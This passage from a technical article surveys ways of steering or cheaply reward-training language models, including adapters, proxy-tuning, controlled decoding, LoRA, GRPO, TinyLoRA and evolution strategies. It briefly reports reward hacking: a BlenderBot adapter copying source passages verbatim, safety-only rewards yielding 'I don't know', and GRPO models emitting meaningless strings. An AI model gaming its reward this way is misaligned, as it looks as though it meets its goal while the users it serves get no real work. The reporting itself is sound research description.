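| GPT-3 | Adapter trained beside distilled GPT-3 | 0.101 | 12.68 |

The adapter was trained with Quark. PPO (0.125) and a variant of PPO (0.136) did about as well, so the approach doesn't depend on one algorithm.

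Perspective also supplied the reward, which again makes the improvement look larger than it did to human raters. In a comparison on 100 prompts, raters found GPT-3's text less toxic with the better adapter in 18% of cases, less toxic without it in 5%, and saw no difference in the rest. For the adapter trained beside GPT-2, the figures were 17% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

On GPT-2, training the adapter worked better than using reinforcement learning to update the model's own parameters. But the adapter and the GPT-2 in this test each have 774 million parameters, so training adjusted as many parameters as PPO or Quark did, and the combined system was twice the size of the models it was compared with. The PPO and Quark scores also came from the earlier Quark project rather than from new runs. The result is good evidence that freezing the base model need not hurt performance,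 but it doesn't show that a small adapter can beat full training of a large model.

The most striking result was on the keyword task, where the adapter raised GPT-3's success rate from 37.0% to 88.5%, slightly above GPT-4's 84.8%. Putting ten worked examples in GPT-3's prompt raised the rate only to 45.7%. With the adapter, fluency as rated by a classifier fell from 94.9 to 92.6. The reward multiplied keyword coverage by this fluency rating. When Lu and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, coverage reached 90.8%, but fluency fell to 83.9. On a scale up to 3, human raters gave the sentences an average of 2.60 for GPT-3, 2.88 for GPT-3 with the adapter and 2.96 for GPT-4, which had no training for this particular test.

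In a further experiment with Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, coverage rose from 28.7% to 81.5%. However, the adapter had seven billion parameters, more than half as many as the base model.

It is hard to tell how much GPT-3 contributed to these scores, because the toxicity and keyword results include no test of the adapter with a distilled stand-in in place of GPT-3. On toxicity, the adapter trained beside GPT-2 scored slightly better with GPT-2 (0.138) than with GPT-3 (0.150). If two small models can do nearly as well on a task this narrow, a customer could avoid paying for GPT-3.

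The adapter is as prone to reward hacking as any other policy. Lu and colleagues trained one for BlenderBot, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, so that its replies would stick to the facts in a given passage. When they rewarded faithfulness alone, many replies were exact copies of the passage. They then multiplied the faithfulness score by scores for how coherent and engaging the reply was. Faithfulness still rose from 10.3 to 76.6, but word overlap with the passage rose from 9.8 to 80.1, well above the 65.2 of the highest-scoring system that had learned from examples, so much of the gain probably still came from copying. In another test, rewarding safety alone produced answers like "I don't know".

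The adapter also slows generation. With GPT-2 as the base, the runtime appendix lists 0.08 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.03 for GPT-2 alone. This is an unfavorable case because the adapter is as large as the base. With GPT-3 as the base, the same adapter would add less than half a percent to the computation if both models ran on the same machines.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues write that their method sometimes outperforms "expensive fine-tuning" of GPT-3. For keywords, they compared it with a GPT-3 that OpenAI's service had fine-tuned on human-written sentences. That model reached 72.9% coverage, and its fluency dropped to 74.0. For toxicity, they compared it with the GPT-3 that was trained further on non-toxic text.

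Both of these are imitation. Nobody in these experiments ran reinforcement learning on GPT-3's parameters, which only OpenAI could have done. The adapter was trained with a reward that matched the final test almost exactly, while the fine-tuned model only saw example sentences that satisfied it. The tests therefore show that training an adapter with a reward can work better than training all the parameters by imitation, but they don't show how the adapter compares with applying the same reward to GPT-3 directly.

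The price comparison is also incomplete. Fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $156.82 and the adapter is listed at $28.59, but the $28.59 covers only the GPT-3 outputs used to train the distilled copy. The group trained that copy and the adapter on its own eight graphics processors, and all training for the project took about 3,000 GPU-hours, according to the appendix. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that is $3,000, or $600 for each of the five tasks, almost four times the price of fine-tuning GPT-3. Some of those hours went into trying different settings, so training a single adapter with known settings would cost less. Still, the apparent saving of more than 80% leaves out the cost of training, which was probably the larger part of the total.

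Lu and colleagues accessed GPT-3, in a version named text-davinci-003, through OpenAI's service. The formula needs a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, but the paper also does not report how many probabilities the service returned at each step or how missing ones were handled. If the service returned only a handful, the adapter could only reorder those tokens, unless the software assigned values to the rest. Anyone repeating the GPT-3 experiments would have to guess these details.

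Working through a service is also slow. For each token, the customer's software has to request the service's probabilities, combine them with the adapter's, choose a token, and send the whole text back with that token added. A 100-token answer to a 50-token prompt takes 100 requests, and the service receives about 10,000 tokens of input instead of 50.

### Experts and anti-experts

Before 2023, researchers had already steered large models with small ones, using example texts rather than a reward. *DExperts* (2021) uses two small models, an "expert" trained on texts with the desired quality, such as non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" trained on texts that lack it. For each possible next token, the method multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, which is equivalent to adding the difference between their logits to the large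 model's logit.

Dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities removes what the two small models have in common. Suppose the large model again gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, like the adapter earlier. If the anti-expert gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ratios of expert to anti-expert are 0.2, 1.5 and 3, and the combined probabilities are about 0.14, 0.52 and 0.34. The third token now gains the most, because the expert gives it three times the probability that the anti-expert gives it. Under the plain product, it rose only to 0.11.

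In Lu and colleagues' tests, DExperts left GPT-3 with a toxicity score of 0.223, compared with 0.101 for the best adapter, and more than doubled perplexity to 23.4. The adapter had an advantage because it was trained on the same score used in the comparison. DExperts is also slower, since it runs three models. Its developers found that it took two to three times as long as plain generation, and Lu and colleagues found that it took four times as long.

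Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the same formula to a different pair of models. Their expert is a small fine-tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning. The ratio measures how fine-tuning changed the small model, and the software applies that change to the large one. Many fine-tuned small models can be downloaded, so a user may not need to train anything.

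There is a good reason to expect this to carry over a reward. Under a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. If a small model has reached that optimum, dividing its probabilities by those of its untuned version leaves only the reward factor and a constant for each prompt:

$$p_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

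The right-hand side is the large model's own optimum for the same reward. This is exact for whole answers but only approximate token by token, because the ratio at each step depends on how the small model would finish the answer, and the large model might finish it differently.

Liu and colleagues named their method proxy-tuning and tested it on Meta's Llama 2 models. The expert was the chat version with seven billion parameters, which Meta had trained with both examples and human feedback. They used it to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and compared the result with Meta's chat model of the same size. On average over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 70 billion parameters, and 91% at 13 billion.

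The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On open-ended instructions, the steered 70-billion-parameter model came within 2.4 points of the chat model, closing 97% of the gap. On arithmetic word problems, it solved 32.0%, compared with 9.6% for the untuned model and 51.8% for the chat model, closing about half the gap. It scored higher than the chat model on truthfulness in open-ended answers, which raises the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct training damages.

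The small expert could also do much of this alone. The seven-billion-parameter chat model solved 23.0% of the arithmetic problems and won 82.5% of its comparisons on open-ended instructions, where the steered 70-billion-parameter model won 88.0%. Steering brought little or no gain in programming. On one benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter code model scored 68.9% alone and 70.7% when it steered the 70-billion-parameter model. On the other, it scored 53.6% alone and 50.6% when steering.

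Proxy-tuning worked much better when Liu and colleagues trained the expert for one task. With an arithmetic expert, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the problems, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model given the same training. In more than 99.7% of the answers, the result also followed four hash signs, as in the training data. An untuned model almost never uses this format, so steering can make very improbable tokens the most probable.

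### Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer

Like IPA, the method of Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, works with any reward, but the small model that they train doesn't write text. It is a value model, which reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward to expect if the base completes it. At each step, the software multiplies the base's probability for every token by a factor that grows with this prediction:

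$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{\le t})}$$

$V$ is the predicted reward after adding the token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. If the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of $V$ are 0, 1 and 0.5, then setting $\lambda$ to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between predicted reward and KL divergence at each token.

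They compared two ways of training the value model. In the simpler one, the base writes complete answers, and the value model learns to predict each answer's final reward from every earlier point in it. These targets are noisy because a promising beginning may happen to end badly. In the second, the target for an unfinished answer is the average of the value model's own predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base's probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Only finished answers have the actual reward as their target, and its effect spreads to earlier points through these averages. The second method's predictions were less noisy, but it needs the base's token probabilities during training too.

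Mudgal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared methods by how much reward each gained for a given KL divergence from the base model. Steering token by token did better than updating the model's own parameters with PPO when the reward was the length of the reply, but it brought little improvement over the methods that update parameters when the reward was a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness.

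A coarser version did much better. The base model writes several candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens, and the software keeps the block with the highest predicted reward and repeats the process from there. On length, choosing among six candidates per block matched drawing 50 complete answers and keeping the best. On helpfulness, choosing by block clearly beat PPO but fell short of choosing among complete answers, probably in part because the value model was less accurate than the reward model it had learned from. The value model picked the answer that people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

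The value model worked about as well with two larger versions of PaLM 2 as with the one it had learned from. Mudgal and colleagues could also combine two value models while the system was running. Steering for helpfulness alone made the replies longer, so they penalized length, which brought the replies back to normal length but made them somewhat less helpful. PPO would have needed another training run for each new balance between helpfulness and length. However, their method has to generate more text for every answer, six times as much when it chooses among six blocks.

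The value model also predicts the reward as if the base model will finish the answer alone, when in fact the steering continues to the end. *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time*, a successor from 2025, addresses this kind of limitation by learning value functions in several rounds, each building on the last. The method raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters against GPT-4 from 30.7% to 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. The base was again a model whose parameters anyone can download.

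### What closed services reveal

These methods differ in what they train, but almost all of them need the same thing from the large model:

| Method | Trained part | Learns from | Needed from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | One small language model | Any reward | Token probabilities |
| DExperts | Two small language models | Texts with and without a quality | Token probabilities |
| Proxy-tuning | One small language model, or none | Examples or a reward | Token probabilities |
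| Controlled decoding by token | One value model | Any reward | Token probabilities |
| Controlled decoding by block | One value model | Any reward | Continuations of an unfinished answer |

When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a closed model, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also treated every request as a new turn in the conversation, so the software could not send back a partial answer and ask for the next token. This limited proxy-tuning to one-token answers.

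They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the answer is a single letter. For the expert, they trained a Llama 2 model on news articles found by searching for the test questions. Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and steering with it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's improvement is statistically reliable but small, especially since the test questions were used to find the articles.

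Even when the service allows unfinished answers, a short list of tokens is a serious restriction, because the software can only promote a token whose probability it receives. Some of the most useful corrections involve improbable tokens, such as the hash signs in the arithmetic test. In the router firm's case, the token that would end an answer early may not be among the top five, or even the top 20, in the middle of a sentence.

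Access to token probabilities has since become patchier. It is hard to tell which OpenAI models offer it without restrictions, because the company's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that the available settings differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". Users compared models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per token. For a time, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more candidates. The error later disappeared for GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The chosen token's probability alone is useless for steering, which requires knowing the alternatives.

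In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the list of probabilities came back empty whenever the request also asked for output in a fixed data format. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspected that even the values OpenAI does return come from a separate calculation that conceals some tokens. If so, any product computed from those values would be slightly wrong.

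The successful requests had reasoning switched off, so a customer who wants token probabilities gives up the long chain of thought, which is much of what makes these models strong. As of late 2026, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding reasoning and coding, but it is unclear whether that model returns any token probabilities.

Whether Google provides log probabilities has depended on the interface as well as the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface and got an error, and a reply on the forum confirmed that this interface did not support them. Google's own interface returns them only for some models before the 3.X series, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for them.

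An outsider in 2026 therefore can't count on steering the strongest closed models token by token, however much hardware they have. The models' owners can, because they have all the probabilities. Anyone with an open-weight model can too, if they have enough memory to run it and a little more for the small model. But someone who can run the large model may also be able to train a small number of added parameters inside it, which avoids running a second model at every token.

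## 2021 to 2026: training far fewer parameters

The usual way to train a small number of added parameters inside a large model is two years older than IPA.

### LoRA

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The software represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by its matrices to produce a new one. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves every original matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

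$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Training then adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original count. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change.

$A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and $B$ converts those 8 into 4,096 outgoing numbers. The correction therefore depends on only eight features of the input, and training determines which eight. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first.

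On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, to about 17.5 million, but it reduced the memory for training only by a factor of 3. The frozen parameters still take up 350 GB, and the trained ones, at 16 bytes each, add less than 0.3 GB. A full update at 16 bytes per parameter would take 2.8 TB, about eight times as much. The reduction in Hu and colleagues' comparison was smaller, probably because their full update stored fewer bytes per parameter or because activations took up much of the memory in both cases.

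LoRA also removes the need for a separate reference model. Switching off the added matrices restores the starting model, so the software can calculate the KL penalty from the same copy. If a short program supplies the reward and there is no value model, reward training at GPT-3's size needs about 350 GB of memory plus activations. A university machine with eight A100s has 640 GB, which might be enough.

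Each extra objective also needs little storage. An adapter (the trained matrices) with 17.5 million parameters is a file of about 35 MB, so the router firm could keep one for support answers and another for sales emails alongside a single copy of the model. One server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them in the same batch. A firm with only one objective can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, and the model then runs as fast as before.

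Training fewer parameters does not help an outsider adapt a closed model. Training still requires holding the whole model in memory and running it to generate every rollout. The gradient for an early layer's adapter also has to pass backward through all the frozen layers after it, which requires their parameters, so the token probabilities that were enough for IPA are not enough here.

### GRPO and direct preference optimization

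PPO's other large expense was the value model, which could be as big as the policy and needed training too. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The software samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

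Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, and the clipped update is the same as in PPO. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The router firm's rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 give advantages of about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong. DAPO, a later version, discards such groups so that they don't dilute the batch.

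The group average is a cruder baseline than a value model because it can't show that an answer was going well until its last line. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. GRPO therefore needs less memory than PPO but more generation, which is the slow part of training. DeepSeek used GRPO to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder competition problems.

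*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two side effects of the formula, which a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects by removing two divisions. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from a program that checks the answer.) The first division is by the length of each answer, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. This favors long wrong answers over short ones. The second division is by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. For example, if one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9.

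Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further and removes the sampling. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves for the reward, which is $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, so the policy can be trained directly on a fixed set of these comparisons, with no separate reward model. For preference data, this is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. It is less suitable when the reward is a program, because someone first has to turn the scores into pairs, and because in its basic form the policy never tries new answers and learns from their scores.

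### Rank-1 adapters

For years it was unclear how much worse LoRA performed than full fine-tuning. The evidence from 2021 came from training on examples, and later work found that LoRA fell behind on very large datasets. In September 2025, John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO, and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested reward training as well and published the results in *LoRA Without Regret*. The company has since sold LoRA training as a service.

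The comparison covered ranks from 1 to 512, and the team searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. For the main reward experiments, they trained the eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded correct answers. They avoided Alibaba's Qwen models for this part because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves math performance, which makes it harder to tell what a model learned from the reward.

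Within the noise of such runs, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both sets, even at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the total. The team then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a larger and harder set of problems. The learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and the models scored similarly on AIME problems they had not trained on. With both methods, the model's reasoning grew longer, and the model began to check its steps and backtrack.

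These results depend on the learning rate and on which layers have adapters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage. The adapters also have to cover all the layers. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had recommended, did worse even with the same number of trained parameters.

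LoRA also reduces computation. Full training performs 6 operations per parameter for each token, and 2 of them compute the gradients of the parameters themselves, which LoRA doesn't need for the frozen matrices. For a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, LoRA skips the $N^2$ multiplications for these gradients and adds about $6Nr$ others, which are few by comparison when $r$ is small. Its total computation is slightly more than two-thirds that of full training.

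The proportional saving is smaller for reinforcement learning as a whole, because generating each token and scoring it with the reference model take as much computation as before. With $N$ now the number of parameters, the total falls from $10N$ to about $8N$ operations per token. The time spent generating rollouts stays the same.

### Bits per rollout

Thinking Machines had expected small adapters to be enough because a reward contains so little information. A program that marks an answer right or wrong returns one of two values, which is at most 1 bit. If a share $p$ of the attempts pass, the average information in each mark is

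$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts pass. When only 1% pass, the result is almost always the expected failure, and the average falls to about 0.08 bits. At that success rate, training needs about 12 attempts to gain one bit, even if each attempt is thousands of tokens long.

A graded reward can carry more information than a pass-or-fail one. The router firm's reward has 51 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so it carries at most 5.7 bits. An example answer carries far more. Typical text contains about 1 bit per token for a language model, so a 1,000-token answer contains about 1,000 bits.

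The policy generated the rollout's text, so the text adds no information about the reward that the policy didn't already contain. The policy gradient multiplies a direction, which depends only on the text, by the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than that one number does.

In the MATH experiment, the team sampled 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Each answer's reward provided at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, could store about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million rollouts, and so at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result too.

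This argument explains why a small adapter could be enough, but doesn't prove that training will find the right values for it. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data. The argument also holds only for policy gradients, and only if a low-rank change can produce the desired behavior. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict the results of its actions, might extract much more information from each attempt.

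### Sparse updates

Researchers can also measure how much reinforcement learning changes a model by training all its parameters and counting which ones moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of their parameters were effectively unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

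The team then repeated two training runs but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. Both restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones. The model trained with direct preference optimization averaged 41.9%, compared with 40.3% in the full run. The model trained with PRIME, a method that also rewards reasoning steps, scored 72.2% on math, compared with 69.8%. The final parameters were nearly the same as in the full runs.

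So far, the way to find out which parameters will change is to do the full training. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the parameters that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. That overlap is probably too small to safely freeze the parameters that didn't change in the first run.

The small changes seem to come from training on text to which the model already assigns a high probability. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own correct answers, without a policy gradient, 91% of the parameters stayed the same. Direct preference optimization on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without).

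Rounding may account for part of the result. The models store their parameters in a 16-bit format whose neighboring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so a parameter can change by less than that during training and still look unchanged in the published file. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning shows that training on a reward usually changes parameters less, but not that most parameters play no part.

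The sparse changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured also differ from LoRA's. They touched few numbers but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas LoRA changes every number in a matrix in only a few independent directions.

The two results are compatible if different changes to the parameters can produce the same behavior. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this. It trained adapters to imitate the token probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. A rank-8 adapter matched that model, and a smaller one with 688,000 parameters came within about one percentage point on a set of math problems. The study cautions that an adapter that can represent the learned behavior may still be too restricted to learn it from the reward.

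### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a learnable update can get. Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which is still millions of numbers in a model of this size, so they developed TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Bigr)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, and describe the directions in which a matrix $W$ has the strongest effect (two in the main experiments). They stay fixed during training, as do the $P_i$, which are small random matrices that each recombine those directions in a different way. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which determine how much of each recombination to add. Many matrices throughout the model can share the same $v_i$, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

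Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training on example solutions instead raised the score to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. We would expect this difference if examples contain much more information that the update has to store.

The starting score of 76% may be misleading. In the team's other experiments, the same untrained model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers in the form that the checker expects. Harder problems are a better test. The team trained the model on competition problems and averaged its scores over six sets:

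| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

A three-billion-parameter version gained much less from a tiny update, achieving 29% of the full gain with 16 trained parameters. Larger models consistently needed fewer trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training a handful might be enough for many tasks in trillion-parameter models.

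Twenty-six bytes seem too few to contain a method for solving competition problems. Morris and colleagues think that the knowledge is already in the model, and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were on math, so we don't know whether training a few hundred parameters could teach a model to write good support answers about a new router. That few parameters almost certainly couldn't store the router's manual if it wasn't in the pretraining data.

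Training 13 parameters also takes hardly less memory than training 3 million. At 16 bytes each, 3 million parameters take up about 48 MB, while an eight-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB just to run. Smaller updates are easier to store and to send between machines. They are also useful for theoretical work, because an update of 208 bits can't hold the answers to thousands of problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to calculate guarantees about how well a trained model will do on new problems.

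### Where small adapters fell short

Yin and colleagues found that full fine-tuning clearly outperformed LoRA. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and rewarded correct answers to about 17,000 math problems. The average score over six test sets rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full fine-tuning, but only to 42.5% with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. VeRA, which trains far fewer parameters, reached 40.7%, and they report that rank-1 adapters also severely limited the model.

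Every method in this comparison used the same learning rate. If the best rate for LoRA is ten times that for full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines found, the adapters may have learned too slowly. However, DoRA, a variant that separates the size of the whole adapted matrix from its direction, scored 46.6% at the shared rate, better than full fine-tuning. The model was also much smaller than those in the successful rank-1 experiments, and Morris and colleagues found that small models need larger updates.

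Large adapters can also fail. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that performance under verifiable rewards was broadly stable at low ranks, fell at rank 64, and collapsed at 128 and above. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) tested small models with a training budget of 24 hours. A general Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned better at rank 256 than at lower ranks, but training at rank 256 was unstable on the math version and nearly collapsed on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

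A lack of capacity can't explain these failures, because a rank-128 adapter has 128 times as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter. The cause is more likely how the adapter is trained. *Structure Over Scale* used the same settings for all ranks, and the change in the collapsed adapters was mostly concentrated in a few directions. It also found that results differed between base models, possibly because of how much pretraining each had.

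LoRA's worst result came from learning procedures, though without a reward. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on example conversations in which an assistant follows a fixed series of steps. On insurance claims, a language model judge gave full fine-tuning an average of 4.47 for task completion and a rank-128 LoRA adapter 2.10. An adapter of that rank should have had more than enough capacity for the 2,700 training conversations. Thinking Machines had found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on examples when capacity isn't the limit, so one of the two results must depend on conditions that nobody has identified yet.

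There is less evidence about rewards outside math. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human preferences. LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning. The router firm could reasonably start with LoRA at a moderate rank on all layers and try several learning rates. If the reward requires a new multi-step procedure and the firm can afford a full update, it would have reason to compare the two.

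### Evolution strategies

All the methods above calculate gradients, which requires storing activations and running the model backward. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, avoid both. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to train all the parameters of models with up to eight billion:

1. The software makes 30 altered versions of the model by adding small random noise to every parameter.
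2. Each version answers the training questions, always choosing its most probable token, and receives an average reward.
3. The software converts the rewards to scores $Z_n$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.
4. It moves the parameters toward the noise in the better versions and away from the noise in the worse ones, then starts again.

If $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in version $n$, $N$ is the number of versions, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update is

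$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Suppose four versions have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their noise values for one parameter are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the parameter rises by 0.78 times the learning rate. For a parameter that doesn't affect the reward, the products of score and noise would tend to cancel out.

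Holding 30 versions of the model at once would take a lot of memory, so the software stores only the random number generator's seed for each. It adds the noise one layer at a time, tests the model, then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it. Training therefore takes little more memory than running the model. By the usual count, it needs about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, even though every parameter changes.

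The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. All methods had the same number of question evaluations:

| Model | Untrained | PPO | Best GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
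| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

It is surprising that this works, because thirty random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions, and earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more versions for much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models may need to change in only a few independent ways, so many different directions lead to an improvement. The success of tiny adapters supports this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

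The team also rewarded a Qwen model for answers as short as a reference answer, such as "Red" for a question about primary colors. Models trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a KL penalty. One possible reason is that the strategy favors parameters whose neighbors also score well, while a way of exploiting the reward may stop working after a small change to the parameters. The experiment covered only one simple task with four runs per setting, so it doesn't show that the method would resist a flawed learned reward or rubric.

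The broader claim that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning rests mainly on results from one puzzle. The team tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, but searched only a small grid of settings. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a follow-up, makes the more modest claim that evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematical reasoning.

Generation can also be slow, because the 30 versions have different parameters and can't easily share one batch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces this problem by giving the noise a low-rank form similar to LoRA's. Every answer in a batch can then come from a different version with little loss of speed, so each update can use far more versions.

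Evolution strategies need only a score for each version of the model, so the service that runs the model doesn't need to calculate gradients. But someone has to add the noise that creates these versions, and a customer who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot do this.

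## 2025 and 2026: what reward training costs on open-weight models

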